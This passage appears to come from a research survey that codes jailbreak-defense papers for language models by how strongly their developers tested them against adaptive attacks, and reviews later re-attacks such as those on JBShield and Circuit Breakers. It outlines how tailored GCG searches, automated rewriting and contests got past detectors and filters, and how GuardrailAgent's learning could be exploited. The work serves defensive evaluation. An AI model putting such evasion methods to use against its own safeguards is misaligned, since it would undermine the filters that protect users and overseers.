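The other four papers were to be the first four Western-led defense papers from the search used for the mainland group. That search returned eight papers. None is confirmed as a Western-led defense paper, and two are still unchecked.

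The four provisionally chosen papers do not follow the rule. Moving the search's start date from January to March 2025 turned up a paper from the University of California, Riverside. Later start dates turned up *DoubtProbe* (2026) and then GuardrailAgent. The fourth, *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025), appeared only when the query used "models" instead of "model". *DoubtProbe* and the single-pass paper will stay in the group only if their lead authors turn out to be Western.

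These changes make the selection of papers less reliable. Later start dates favor newer papers, and every change of date or wording gives the person searching another chance to choose which papers to include.

### Representation Trajectory Verification

Derya and Sunar developed their detector, RTV, after designing an attack on JBShield, the detector from Wuhan University. JBShield measures each of its two concepts in a single layer. In the layer the attack targeted, the attack prompts fell between harmless and harmful ones, but in a deeper layer they moved toward the harmful ones. Derya and Sunar therefore built RTV to examine several layers together.

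RTV starts from the refusal direction, which is the difference between the model's average internal states on harmful and harmless prompts. Earlier research had found that this direction largely controls whether a model refuses. For each new prompt, RTV calculates how closely the model's internal state lines up with the refusal direction, on a scale from −1 to 1. It does this at three layers for each of the last five tokens, and the resulting 15 numbers are called a fingerprint.

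RTV compares the fingerprint with those of 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts. It measures the distance to each group, allowing for how much the group normally varies. If d₊ is the distance to the harmless group, d₋ the distance to the harmful group and T a threshold, the rule is:

- flag the prompt if min(d₊, d₋) > T

A plain harmful request usually passes this check because it resembles other harmful requests, and the model must then refuse it. RTV should flag only prompts that resemble neither group. Unlike JBShield, it needs no jailbreak examples.

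#### Tests with existing prompts

Derya and Sunar first replayed 164 prompts from their attack on JBShield. RTV caught all of them when its threshold was set to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts. When limited to flagging 1% of ordinary prompts, it caught 133, or 81%. The stricter limit matters because a chatbot that wrongly flagged one ordinary message in 20 would annoy many users.

The perfect score is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Derya and Sunar designed RTV after studying how prompts from this attack behaved in different layers. They did not, however, use those prompts to set the threshold.

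They then tested RTV on nine published attacks, with 50 prompts from each. RTV caught every prompt from five of the attacks and 96% from a sixth. It did worse on the other three:

| Attack | Caught by JBShield | Caught by RTV |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98% | 88% |
| AutoDAN | 97% | 72% |
| PAIR | 77% | 58% |

PAIR uses a language model to rewrite a request in natural language, and 42% of its prompts got past RTV. Some of those prompts may not have produced a forbidden answer, so the attack success rate may be lower than 42%. An attacker could still use PAIR instead of a tailored attack.

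#### The tailored attacks

For the defense-aware tests, Derya and Sunar gave the attacker the model's parameters and every detail of RTV, including its threshold. They made two altered versions of GCG, one that tried to weaken refusal in layer 18 and one that tried to weaken it in layers 18 and 32. Both also had a term intended to make the fingerprint look harmless. Each search could run for up to 600 steps per request.

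| Attack | Defense | ASR | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier attack on JBShield | JBShield's detector | 53.4% | 39.6 |
| Earlier attack on JBShield | RTV | 0% | 39.6 |
| Tailored to RTV, layer 18 | RTV | 4% | 526.4 |
| Tailored to RTV, layers 18 and 32 | RTV | 7% | 514.5 |

The abstract reports the best result as a 7% ASR at 13 times the computation. The 13 is the ratio of steps in the attack on RTV (514.5) to steps in the researchers' own attack on JBShield (39.6). It doesn't measure computing time or compare RTV with an undefended model.

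The ratio also depends on the 600-step limit, because most searches failed after using most or all of their steps. With this limit, the ratio could not have exceeded about 15, and a higher limit could have raised it without any change to RTV. The ratio shows that the attack on RTV usually ran for much longer, but not how long a successful attack would take.

The 7% figure comes from 100 prompts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 3% to 14%. If both tailored attacks used the same requests, an attacker who tried both would succeed on between 7% and 11% of them.

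Derya and Sunar argue that most requests have no workable solution, because successful searches finished quickly, after an average of 181 steps with the stronger attack. But the failed searches may have gotten stuck instead. Restarting them from different random strings would help show which explanation is right.

Their work on JBShield is a reason to be cautious about the RTV result. Their first altered attack on JBShield succeeded on at most 6.1% of prompts, and they reached 53.4% only after trying two more designs. They report two designs against RTV, with an attack success rate of 7% after the second. That could mean that RTV is strong, or that they had not yet found a better attack.

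#### A problem with the attack's formula

The paper gives the first tailored attack as a quantity for the search to minimize. In simplified notation, it is:

- −(alignment with the refusal direction in layer 18) + λ / (d₊² + ε)

Here λ is a weight and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Derya and Sunar say the second term pulls the fingerprint toward the harmless group, but as printed it pushes the fingerprint away, because the search minimizes the fraction and the fraction shrinks as d₊ grows. That would usually make the prompt easier for RTV to flag. Adding λd₊² instead would have pulled the fingerprint closer.

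This may be only a misprint. The code was not public when the paper appeared, so readers could not check which formula the researchers ran. One result fits the more worrying explanation, that they ran the formula as printed. In a pilot with 20 prompts, Derya and Sunar tried five values of λ from 0.1 to 5, and the smallest gave the highest ASR. If the second term was hindering the attack, reducing its weight would help. But a correct term can also hinder the attack if it has too much weight, so the pilot doesn't show which formula they ran.

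The paper's explanation of why RTV resists attack has a related problem. According to the paper, the attacker's two goals conflict because making the model comply means moving away from the refusal direction, while looking harmless requires a positive alignment with it. But the first term in the formula is the negative of this alignment, so minimizing it raises the alignment. In the paper's measurements, harmless prompts have a positive alignment in layer 18 and harmful prompts a negative one. Raising the alignment should therefore make a harmful prompt look more harmless in that layer, so the same change seems to serve both goals.

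The confusion may come from the sign of the refusal direction. The paper defines the direction as running from harmless to harmful prompts, which would normally give harmful prompts the higher alignment, but harmless prompts had the higher alignment in the measurements.

A different explanation in the paper is more convincing. An attack that changes the model's internal state in layer 18 has little control over what later layers do with it, so the fingerprint can still look odd in layer 32. The attack that targeted both layers did slightly better, as expected if this is right, but a difference of three requests in 100 could easily be chance.

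#### Why RTV is at level 2

The attacker knew the whole defense, and the researchers adapted the attack to it. The test reaches level 2 even if the second term was wrong, because the scale is based on what testers tried, not how well they did it.

RTV does not reach level 3. Both attacks are versions of GCG, and the limit of 600 steps is only slightly above that of an ordinary GCG run. No outside attackers took part. All the tests used Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, so it is unclear whether the results would hold for other models.

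Derya and Sunar leave testing against one stronger attacker to future work. This attacker can directly change the numbers that represent the words of a prompt, instead of choosing real words. Such attacks had already beaten detectors that applied the same distance measure to a model's raw internal state. Someone with a copy of the model could run one, but an ordinary chatbot user could not.

### Constitutional Classifiers

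Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, published in early 2025, are filters for a model's input and output. Anthropic wrote a set of rules, called a constitution, that describes permitted and forbidden content. It then trained the filters on examples that language models generated from these rules. The output filter checks an answer as the model writes it, so it can stop the answer partway through.

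Anthropic offered outsiders money to find a universal jailbreak for an early version of its jailbreak defense, meaning one method that would get detailed answers to most of a set of forbidden questions. They spent more than 3,000 hours trying, by Anthropic's estimate, and none of them found one.

This result does not mean the ASR was zero. Someone who got answers to only a few of the questions would have failed by Anthropic's standard, whereas most jailbreak papers would count each answer as a success. Anthropic's standard makes sense if the main worry is an attacker who needs help with many steps of a dangerous project, but it is less suitable if a single forbidden answer could do serious harm. Either way, the result cannot be compared with RTV's 7%.

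More than 3,000 hours of skilled work is a lot for this field, but level 3 also requires that the outside attackers knew about the defense. They would have needed to know, at least in outline, that separate filters were checking the input and output, not just which questions the model must not answer. People can learn some of this by trial and error, for example by noticing that an answer stops halfway, but the paper would need to show what the attackers knew.

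The outsiders attacked an early version of Anthropic's classifiers. That version refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic improved it and tested the new version with automated evaluations, using jailbreaks held back from training. The hours outsiders spent attacking the early version cannot by themselves give the improved one a high level. If the automated evaluations only replayed prompts, they would rate level 0.

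Anthropic also ran a public trial in February 2025, after the paper appeared, and reported that one participant found a universal jailbreak. The paper has no level yet because these points have not been checked against its full text. Its level may also depend on whether a coder treats the early or the improved classifiers as the main defense.

### GuardrailAgent: a defense that adapts to fixed attacks

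*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of two agents built on language models. The input agent compares each user message with known jailbreak prompts, then with summaries of attack strategies taken from research papers. If the message passes, the protected model answers it, and the output agent compares the answer with examples of harmful responses.

The system updates these collections automatically by searching for new datasets and papers. It also saves prompts for future use when the input agent misses a jailbreak but the output agent catches the answer.

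All five authors work at CISPA, and the paper has no listed venue. The researchers tested GuardrailAgent on more than 1,400 harmful prompts with three protected models: ChatGLM3-6B, Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo. They chose models with weak built-in safety so that the results would mainly reflect the guardrail. GuardrailAgent caught 93% to 94% of the prompts for each model. Llama Guard 4, the best of the other defenses compared, caught 69% to 73%.

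The average hides large differences between attacks. GuardrailAgent caught at least 98% of prompts that used fixed templates or simple encodings, as one would expect from a system that stores known jailbreaks. It did worse on three of the five attacks that search for a prompt that works on a particular model:

| Attack | Caught, ChatGLM3-6B | Caught, Vicuna-7B | Caught, GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
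| AutoDAN | 100% | 100% | Not reported |
| GPTFuzz | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GCG | 93.8% | 80.6% | Not reported |
| TAP | 78.1% | 82.5% | 90.6% |
| PAIR | 75.6% | 76.9% | 70.0% |

As with RTV, the missed prompts cannot be converted directly into an ASR. The figures also contain small inconsistencies, so some care is warranted. A prompt counts as caught overall if the defense flags either the prompt or the answer, so the overall rate cannot be lower than the rate for prompts alone. Yet for Llama Guard 4 on GPT-3.5-turbo, the paper reports 69.4% for prompts alone and 69.1% overall. The difference is too small to affect the ranking.

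The level depends on how the researchers produced the attack prompts. Chang and colleagues took them from the JailbreakRadar benchmark and the WildJailbreak dataset. Some of the attacks had used feedback from the protected model, but the description doesn't indicate that any used feedback from GuardrailAgent. The main evaluation therefore looks like a replay, which is level 0. This level is provisional, and a rerun or tailored attack described in an appendix would raise it.

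In their threat model, Chang and colleagues assume a "powerful and unconstrained adversary" who may have full access to the protected model. But they do not say whether this attacker also knows how GuardrailAgent works, and the main evaluation does not use such knowledge.

The paper also calls the defense itself adaptive. In one experiment, the researchers started GuardrailAgent with empty collections and let it learn from its mistakes. After an average of 90 attack prompts, its detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80.0%. This experiment was not an adaptive test, but it is evidence that GuardrailAgent can learn to recognize a repeated attack.

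An informed attacker could exploit the way GuardrailAgent learns. It saves a missed prompt only if the output agent catches the answer, so it does not learn from attacks that get past both agents. The collections also draw on public sources, so an attacker can read those sources and avoid the strategies they describe. A level 2 test could search for prompts that differ from the stored ones and lead to answers that the output agent does not recognize as harmful.

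### Skipping layers in a model without safety training

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, look for jailbreaks in a model's internal state, as RTV does, but use a different kind of mathematics. They give the model a collection of harmless and jailbreak prompts and record its internal numbers in each layer. For each layer, these form a three-dimensional array X, with one dimension for the prompts, one for the positions in the text and one for the numbers at each position. They approximate the array as a sum of R simple patterns:

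- X ≈ a₁∘b₁∘c₁ + a₂∘b₂∘c₂ + … + a_R∘b_R∘c_R

The symbol ∘ combines three lists of numbers into an array. The first list in each pattern has one number per prompt, so each prompt gets R numbers that summarize how the model processed it. A small classifier uses these numbers to separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts.

The researchers train a classifier for each layer to find where the two kinds of prompt differ most. For each new prompt, the defense skips the layers that show the strongest signs of a jailbreak. Kadali and Papalexakis point out that such signs do not prove that a layer causes the jailbreak. So only an experiment can show whether skipping those layers helps.

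Kadali and Papalexakis report that their defense blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts and preserved normal behavior on 94% of harmless prompts. They tested it on a version of Llama 3.1 8B with the safety training removed, because a safety-trained model might refuse on its own, which would make it hard to tell what the defense had contributed.

Testing on a model with little or no safety training is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of skipping layers, but it makes the result hard to compare with an ordinary attack success rate. The defense failed to block 22% of attempts, and that figure could be higher or lower on a safety-trained model. An attacker might not need a jailbreak against the modified model, so it would also be useful to know how the defense handles plain harmful requests.

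The paper belongs in the Western-led group because both authors work at the University of California, Riverside. It has no level yet because the 78% could come from replayed prompts or from attacks run with the defense in place. An attacker who knows about the defense and has access to the parameters could calculate the same summary numbers for each candidate prompt and favor prompts that look harmless in the layers that matter most.

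### The six other papers without a full reading

The four older defenses are historical data points. They work in different ways, so an informed attacker would need a different method for each:

- SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and goes by how the model responds to most of the copies. An informed attacker would search for a prompt that still works after such changes.
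- Robust Prompt Optimization adds a piece of protective text to the prompt, which its developers optimized in advance. An informed attacker would run the search with that text in place.
- SafeDecoding trains a second model to refuse harmful requests and uses it to adjust the main model's choice of each word. An informed attacker would search for prompts that mislead the two models together.
- Circuit Breakers trains a model to divert harmful internal states before they lead to harmful output. An informed attacker would search for prompts that lead to harmful internal states the model has not learned to divert.

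One clue to the Circuit Breakers paper's level comes from Derya and Sunar, who mention that its original tests included an attack that directly changes the numbers representing the prompt. They add that another team later modified this attack and broke the defense. If the original developers ran the attack on the trained model, their paper is at least at level 1. It reaches level 2 only if they also altered the attack to counter their own training method.

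*DoubtProbe* and the single-pass paper are more recent, so their levels would be better evidence of current practice. *DoubtProbe* proposes a defense that needs no access to the model's parameters, and the other paper's method is meant to detect a jailbreak in a single pass through the model. Neither description shows how the researchers tested the defense.

### Practice within the group

| Defense | Date | Lead institution | Venue | Strongest test coded so far | Result | Level |
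|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTV | 2026 | Worcester Polytechnic Institute | Preprint | Two versions of GCG altered for RTV | ASR 4% and 7% | 2 |
| GuardrailAgent | 2026 | CISPA | None named | Prompts from existing collections | 6% to 7% missed | 0 (uncertain) |
| Constitutional Classifiers | 2025 | Anthropic | Not coded | Not coded | Not coded | Not coded |
| Layer skipping | 2026 | University of California, Riverside | None named | Not coded | Not coded | Not coded |
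| *DoubtProbe* | 2026 | Not confirmed | Not coded | Not coded | Not coded | Not coded |
| Single-pass detection | 2025 | Not confirmed | Not coded | Not coded | Not coded | Not coded |
| SmoothLLM | Before 2025 | Not confirmed | Not coded | Not coded | Not coded | Not coded |
| Robust Prompt Optimization | Before 2025 | Not confirmed | Not coded | Not coded | Not coded | Not coded |
| Circuit Breakers | Before 2025 | Not confirmed | Not coded | Not coded | Not coded | Not coded |
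| SafeDecoding | Before 2025 | Not confirmed | Not coded | Not coded | Not coded | Not coded |

At least one of the ten papers contains a defense-aware attack. If GuardrailAgent stays at level 0, the share of papers with such an attack could be anywhere from 10% to 90%. RTV was likely from the start to reach a high level, because its developers had just broken someone else's defense and knew how to design such an attack. GuardrailAgent was found through a search and may be closer to ordinary practice, but we can't tell what is ordinary from one paper.

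The two coded papers had different aims. Derya and Sunar wanted to know whether an informed attacker could defeat a detector, so they tested their own against such an attacker. Chang and colleagues wanted a defense that keeps up with new jailbreaks, so they measured how quickly GuardrailAgent learned. Their experiments suit that aim but don't show what happens when an attacker studies GuardrailAgent itself.

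The papers in this group don't yet show whether companies test their defenses harder than universities do, because the only one confirmed to come from a company has no level. Money probably matters most at level 3, since few university groups could pay outsiders for thousands of hours of attacks, and a large automated search also needs a lot of computing. Level 2 is much cheaper. Derya and Sunar reached it as a team of two, using one small public model and a modified version of a published algorithm.

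## What later attacks on published defenses show

Developers' own defense-aware tests have so far been a poor guide to whether their defenses hold. JBShield's developers, at Wuhan University, reported that their tailored attacks never succeeded on Llama-3-8B. Two researchers in the US then designed a different tailored attack and reached an attack success rate of 53.4% against JBShield's detector on the same model. Such re-attacks don't prove that the original tests were worthless, because defenses with weaker tests failed too. They may also make failure look more common than it is, since researchers have little reason to publish an attack that didn't work.

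The pattern is older than language models. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) write in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that most ad hoc defenses of the past decade seemed effective until later evaluations exposed their flaws.

### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attack

The largest set of re-attacks on language model defenses comes from Nasr and colleagues, who posted it in October 2025 and presented it at USENIX Security 2026. They used four kinds of attack, with different knowledge and budgets:

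- Reinforcement learning, in which a language model improves its attacks from the scores they receive. The researchers gave it the methods section of the paper behind each defense, and it had 32 sessions of five attempts per request.
- Automated search, in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts. It saw the defended system's output and, for detectors, the detector's confidence score. It could send up to 800 queries.
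- Gradient search with the GCG algorithm, which needs the model's parameters. The researchers used it only on Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO).
- An online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

For each defense, they chose the attack they expected to work best. The table gives the highest ASR from an automated attack across the underlying models they tried.

| Defense | Guards against | Lead institution (provisional) | Highest automated ASR |
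|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompt injection | Microsoft | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt injection | LearnPrompting | 100% |
| RPO | Jailbreaks | University of Illinois | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Jailbreaks | Gray Swan AI | 100% |
| StruQ | Prompt injection | University of California, Berkeley | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Prompt injection | University of California, Berkeley, and Meta | 96% |
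| Protect AI Detector | Prompt injection | Protect AI | 94% |
| PromptGuard | Prompt injection | Meta | 99% |
| PIGuard | Prompt injection | Washington University in St. Louis | 71% |
| Model Armor | Prompt injection | Google | 90% |
| DataSentinel | Prompt injection | Pennsylvania State University | Over 80% (accuracy on the attacker's task) |
| MELON | Prompt injection | University of California, Santa Barbara | 95% |

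The institutions still need checking against the papers' title pages. If they are right, all 12 defenses come from the US, so these results can't show whether Chinese defenses hold up better or worse. The attack team included Sander Schulhoff, who wrote the guide to Prompt Sandwiching that Nasr and colleagues cite, and Chawin Sitawarin, one of StruQ's developers, so not all of the attackers were outsiders.

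Only two of the 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are jailbreak defenses. Both date from 2024, so their results describe older defenses. Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures may not be comparable across defenses, because they tested each one with the procedure from its original paper.

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defenses but left out any that fix the system's plan of action before it reads outside material, because their attack was certain to fail against these in most of the test scenarios. Such defenses work only for some tasks, but leaving them out means that "none of the 12 survived" applies only to the kinds of defense that the attack had a chance of beating.

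The underlying model also mattered. With GPT-5 Mini, automated search succeeded in 47% to 81% of cases, depending on the defense, and in 75% with no defense. The benchmark's fixed attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense, so a developer who tested only with that attack and model could have reported a perfect score for a filter that did nothing.

One experiment tested how much knowing the defense helps an attacker. Against MELON, with Llama-3.3-70B as the underlying model, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about how the defense worked, so a generic search was enough to break it. With full knowledge of the paper and the code, the search succeeded 95% of the time.

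The results for RPO suggest something similar. Reinforcement learning reached 98% and GCG 96%. Nasr and colleagues say they followed GCG's original 2023 paper and describe no change to counter RPO. A level 1 test can therefore be enough to reveal a weak defense if the attack runs against the whole system and works well.

DataSentinel is a better test of whether adaptive testing predicts robustness, because the paper already included what it called adaptive attacks. In the re-attack, the attacker redirected the model about as successfully as with no defense.

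### The re-attack on JBShield

JBShield is the only mainland-led defense in the sample known to have faced a defense-aware re-attack. Some re-attacks come from Chinese groups. The Wuhan group behind MTK, for example, wrote separate attacks for four earlier detectors.

Derya and Sunar gave their attacker the model's parameters and full details of JBShield, including its thresholds, and allowed up to 600 steps per request. They used the same model and automated judge as the original JBShield paper, but tested 100 requests instead of 50.

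Across five configurations, the ASR against the detector ranged from 40.6% to 53.4% and averaged 46.2%. One configuration used requests from JBShield's own test set and reached 48.4%, so a change of benchmark does not explain the gap from the original 0%. Against the full defense, the ASR was between 23.5% and 30.7%.

These percentages leave out requests for which the search produced no attack prompt. In the strongest configuration, the search produced 88 prompts for 100 requests, and 47 of those prompts succeeded, so the ASR over all requests would be 47%. Including all requests lowers the average over the five configurations from 46.2% to about 43%.

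The weakness does not seem to come from an unlucky choice of reference prompts. Derya and Sunar rebuilt JBShield with 10 to 50 examples of each kind (the original used 30) and attacked each version. The attack succeeded 43.6% to 64.1% of the time against the detector and up to 38.0% of the time against the full defense.

Derya and Sunar's earlier attempts show how easily a tailored test can miss such a weakness. One design targeted only the detector's two scores, which they weighted in six different ways. The ASR was 0% with one weighting and 50% with another. Both versions are defense-aware, so a paper reporting either would be at level 2.

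It is unclear why the original tailored attacks failed. According to Derya and Sunar, the JBShield paper does not describe these attacks in detail, and no code for them was public. In their own experiments, ordinary GCG also failed to get past the detector, which confirmed one of the paper's results.

The re-attack was limited to one of the five models in the original paper, and all the attacks were variations on GCG. Derya and Sunar also had a stake in JBShield's failure because they were proposing RTV as a replacement.

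### Three re-attacks on Circuit Breakers

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* appeared in June 2024. A month later, Schwinn and Geisler disputed its robustness claims in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*. Derya and Sunar report that Schwinn and Geisler made only three changes to an attack from the original evaluation and reached a 100% attack success rate on both released models.

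That attack changes the numbers that represent the prompt, so a company that offers a chatbot without releasing its parameters could reasonably exclude it from the threat model. But Nasr and colleagues later reached 100% with ordinary text, which any user can type.

*Breaking Circuit Breakers*, another re-attack, suggests why the original tests missed the problem. Every attack in those tests had the same kind of goal. The defense was moderately vulnerable when the re-attack changed the details of that goal, and highly vulnerable to an attack with a different goal. Testing many attacks therefore gives less assurance than it seems to if they all share the same kind of goal.

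### One defense, two attackers

A failed re-attack can also be misleading. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards, separately and combined, on two older models. The attacker knew which safeguard it faced, and the main attack ran for 30 rounds with 24 candidate prompts per round. The table shows some results on Vicuna-7B, based on 100 harmful requests and three runs.

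| Safeguard | ASR, one fixed attack string | ASR, defense-aware search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 74% |
| Filter for improbable text | 0% | 72% |
| Method based on SmoothLLM | 5% | 65% |
| Guard model | 0% | 3% |

The filter did as well as the guard model against the fixed string, but it was almost useless against the search. The search got past the guard model on only 3% of requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed then tried another kind of attack, in which a language model rewrites its own prompts. This attack got past the guard model on 19% of requests, with one thirtieth of the search's budget.

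A large budget therefore doesn't guarantee a demanding test, which is a problem for level 3 of the coding scale because budget is one of its criteria. It also means the guard model's 3% described its strength against only one kind of attacker.

Alotaibi and Ahmed describe their results as the outcome of a harder test, "not a correction of the original papers". That description is fair because they chose their own settings for each safeguard and ran the main experiments on a weakly protected model from 2023. The 65% therefore does not show how well SmoothLLM works as its developers built it.

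### Larger budgets and later knowledge

Defense developers can reply that later attackers have more money and know more. This reply is strongest against the work of Nasr and colleagues. Few university groups could recruit 500 people, as they did, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote their search attacks, did not exist when researchers developed RPO and Circuit Breakers.

The way these jailbreak defenses failed suggests that their papers could have tested stronger attacks. GCG was already public when RPO appeared. Schwinn and Geisler's attack on circuit breakers took a month and a few changes to an existing attack. Derya and Sunar's attack on JBShield stopped after about 40 steps on average. One of their earlier versions reached a 50% success rate using only JBShield's two scores, so JBShield could have included that test.

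Even the automated search often needed few queries. When it succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110 across the combinations of defense and model that Nasr and colleagues tested. Each query took a lot of computation, though, because one large model wrote the attack and another scored it.

It is only fair to judge how carefully developers tested their defense by the attacks and money available to them at the time. But those limits are no reason to rely on the defense today, since real attackers also learn from later research.

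Nasr and colleagues say they did not try to measure how hard each defense is to break. Their results therefore leave open whether a defense increases the resources an attack needs, which could be useful. They accept that detectors can stop unsophisticated attackers.

### How far noise blurs the comparison

Comparing an original ASR with a later one also assumes that both teams measured the same thing. The most obvious source of error is the automated judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for about 6,600 responses that one judge had flagged as harmful. On these responses, four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average.

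The human labels suggest that most of the flagged responses were harmless, although the paper contains a mistake at this point. It lists 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, which is the wrong way round. The counts fit its remark that responses became rarer as the harm score rose, so the harmful share was probably 22%. The researchers propose a simple correction:

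- corrected ASR = reported ASR × share of flagged responses that are really harmful

Automated judges can also miss successful attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed had a person label 618 responses, chosen mostly because they were difficult for the automated judge to classify. The person labeled 494 of them harmful, while the automated judging labeled 402 harmful. A published ASR therefore isn't necessarily too high.

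Chance also affects the results. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) generated ten answers to each attack prompt and scored them all. For nearly one prompt in five, the scores ranged from the lowest possible to the highest. A team that judges one answer per prompt may therefore report a much lower ASR than a team that counts the worst of ten.

Small technical choices also widen the spread in attack success rates (ASRs). In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran GCG on one model with several reasonable setups and got ASRs from 71% to 85%. They also note that small tests are imprecise. With 75 successes on 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 58%.

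Whether success is counted by group, individual or submission can matter even more. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that Nasr and colleagues used in both their contest and their automated search, for a collective ASR of 100%. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%. Yet in one MELON challenge, only 0.4% of all submissions worked. The participants didn't know whether a defense was in place, so the contest doesn't meet level 3's requirement for a test by informed outsiders.

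None of this can fully explain the JBShield result. Zero successes in 50 attempts is compatible with a true ASR of up to about 7%, while 47 successes in 88 is compatible with one between 43% and 64%. Even if only 22% of those 47 successes were real, the ASR would be about 12%, still above 7%. Judging errors are a smaller concern for the re-attacks by Nasr and colleagues, who checked the attacks by hand.

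Smaller gaps, such as the one between MTK's 13% and 17% on two models, could be due to chance. The warnings about noise are not independent of the re-attacks, since Leo Schwinn worked on the Circuit Breakers re-attack, the paper by Beyer and colleagues, and *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

### What a level 2 code tells a reader

A level 2 code means that the developers tried at least one defense-aware attack. Apart from judging errors, an informed attacker can achieve at least the resulting ASR, because the developers already did. For JBShield on Llama-3-8B this minimum was 0%, so readers could learn almost nothing from it about what a better attack could do.

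There is also no evidence yet that defenses at level 2 hold more often than defenses at level 0 or 1. JBShield and DataSentinel failed despite their developers' adaptive tests, but two cases cannot establish a failure rate. To measure the difference, researchers would have to attack a sample of defenses from each level with the same knowledge and budget, then publish both the failed and successful attacks.

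Until someone does this, one clue to whether a reported result is believable is whether the tailored attack did better than the generic one. By that measure, MTK's 17% is more believable than JBShield's 0%, although no outside team is known to have attacked MTK.

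## How the comparison changes with the sample and the coding

The two groups tie on defense-aware testing, with two of the four coded mainland-led papers and one of the two coded Western-led papers reaching level 2. The mainland group moves ahead if generic attacks count as adaptive, and the Western group moves ahead if the border papers are counted in it. None of these differences means much yet, because only six of the 20 papers have a level, which is too few to show a difference between the groups.

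### The combined grid

Each cell gives the mainland-led papers first and the Western-led papers second. The denominators count only papers that have a level.

| Sample | Level 1 or higher | Level 2 or higher | Level 3 | Papers without a level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 clearly assigned papers | 3 of 4; 1 of 2 | 2 of 4; 1 of 2 | 0 of 4; 0 of 2 | 6; 8 |
| Reviewed papers only | 1 of 1; none coded | 1 of 1; none coded | 0 of 1; none coded | Not known |
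| Security conferences only | 1 of 1; none coded | 1 of 1; none coded | 0 of 1; none coded | Not known |
| AI and language conferences only | None coded | None coded | None coded | Not known |
| First posted in 2025 or 2026 | 3 of 4; 1 of 2 | 2 of 4; 1 of 2 | 0 of 4; 0 of 2 | 2; 4 |
| Border papers added to the Chinese side | 5 of 6; 1 of 2 | 4 of 6; 1 of 2 | 0 of 6; 0 of 2 | 8; 8 |
| Border papers added to the Western side | 3 of 4; 3 of 4 | 2 of 4; 3 of 4 | 0 of 4; 0 of 4 | 6; 10 |

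In the first row, the mainland group leads by 75% to 50% at level 1 or higher, and the groups are equal at the two stricter cut-offs. Limiting the sample to recent papers does not change these counts, because all six coded papers are from 2025 or 2026.

The rows for venues are nearly empty because JBShield, which appeared at USENIX Security, is the only coded paper in the two main groups with a known reviewed venue. In the row for security conferences, 100% of the mainland papers contain a defense-aware attack, but that figure describes only JBShield, and the row has no Western paper for comparison.

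The border papers make the most difference, because both of the coded ones, SelfDefend and Gradient Cuff, are at level 2. Adding them to the Chinese side, as many people would because they count Hong Kong as part of China, widens the gap at level 1 from 25 to 33 percentage points and turns the tie at level 2 into a Chinese lead of 17 points. Adding them to the Western side closes the gap at level 1 and gives the West a lead of 25 points at level 2. Few people would call Hong Kong universities Western, so the last row is mainly a check on how far the result can move.

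The 14 papers without a level could change the result even more. Once they are coded, the count at level 2 could be between 2 and 8 of the 10 mainland papers and between 1 and 9 of the 10 Western ones, so either group could have the higher count. For papers from 2025 and 2026, the ranges are 2 to 4 of 6 mainland papers and 1 to 5 of 6 Western ones. Coding the six papers from those years that have no level would be the quickest way to get a usable comparison of current practice.

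### Changing the coding rules

Three of the six codes are uncertain, and two of them could change which group leads at level 1. If EDDF generated its attack prompts on the unprotected model, it drops to level 0 and the groups tie. If GuardrailAgent reran its attacks with the defense in place, it rises to level 1 and the West leads, with 2 of 2 papers against China's 3 of 4.

Coding *STAIR* as partial would also break the tie at level 2. Its main text reports results for two published attacks, PAIR and PAP, and describes no attack adapted to counter the model's safety reasoning. Unless an appendix contains one, the paper belongs at level 0 or 1, depending on whether the attacks were run against the newly trained model. The mainland count at level 2 would then be 2 of 5, or 40%, compared with 50% for the West.

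A coder could instead accept each paper's own description of its tests. JBShield, MTK, EDDF and RTV would then count as adaptively tested, or 3 of 4 mainland papers and 1 of 2 Western ones, the same count as at level 1. This rule is permissive because a paper can define "adaptive attack" broadly. *Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning* (2025), for instance, uses the term for any method that treats jailbreaking as an optimization problem and refines a question step by step.

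*SafeInt* (2025), which is outside the sample, is harder to code. It proposes a defense that changes a model's internal representations and assumes an attacker who knows about the defense and has access to the defended model. The attacker runs GCG and AutoDAN on that model. With GPT as the judge, the attacks succeeded on 0% to 6% of requests. The paper describes no change to either algorithm, so the test is at level 1 on the scale used here. A coder who went by what the attacker knew would choose level 2.

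The difference between these two rules matters most for defenses built into the model, because any unaltered attack algorithm run on such a model also targets the defense. The looser rule would therefore favor a group of papers with many training methods over a group with many filters.

Copying codes from other papers is also risky. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues compare 20 jailbreak detectors in a table with a column for adaptive attacks. They mark four detectors, including their own, as able to cope with such attacks, 12 as unable, and four as not applicable. The column records whether a detector withstands adaptive attacks, not whether its developers tried any, so it cannot be used to count adaptive testing. JBShield is marked as unable, although its developers tested it against three altered attacks, and SelfDefend is marked as not applicable, although its developers also ran tailored attacks.

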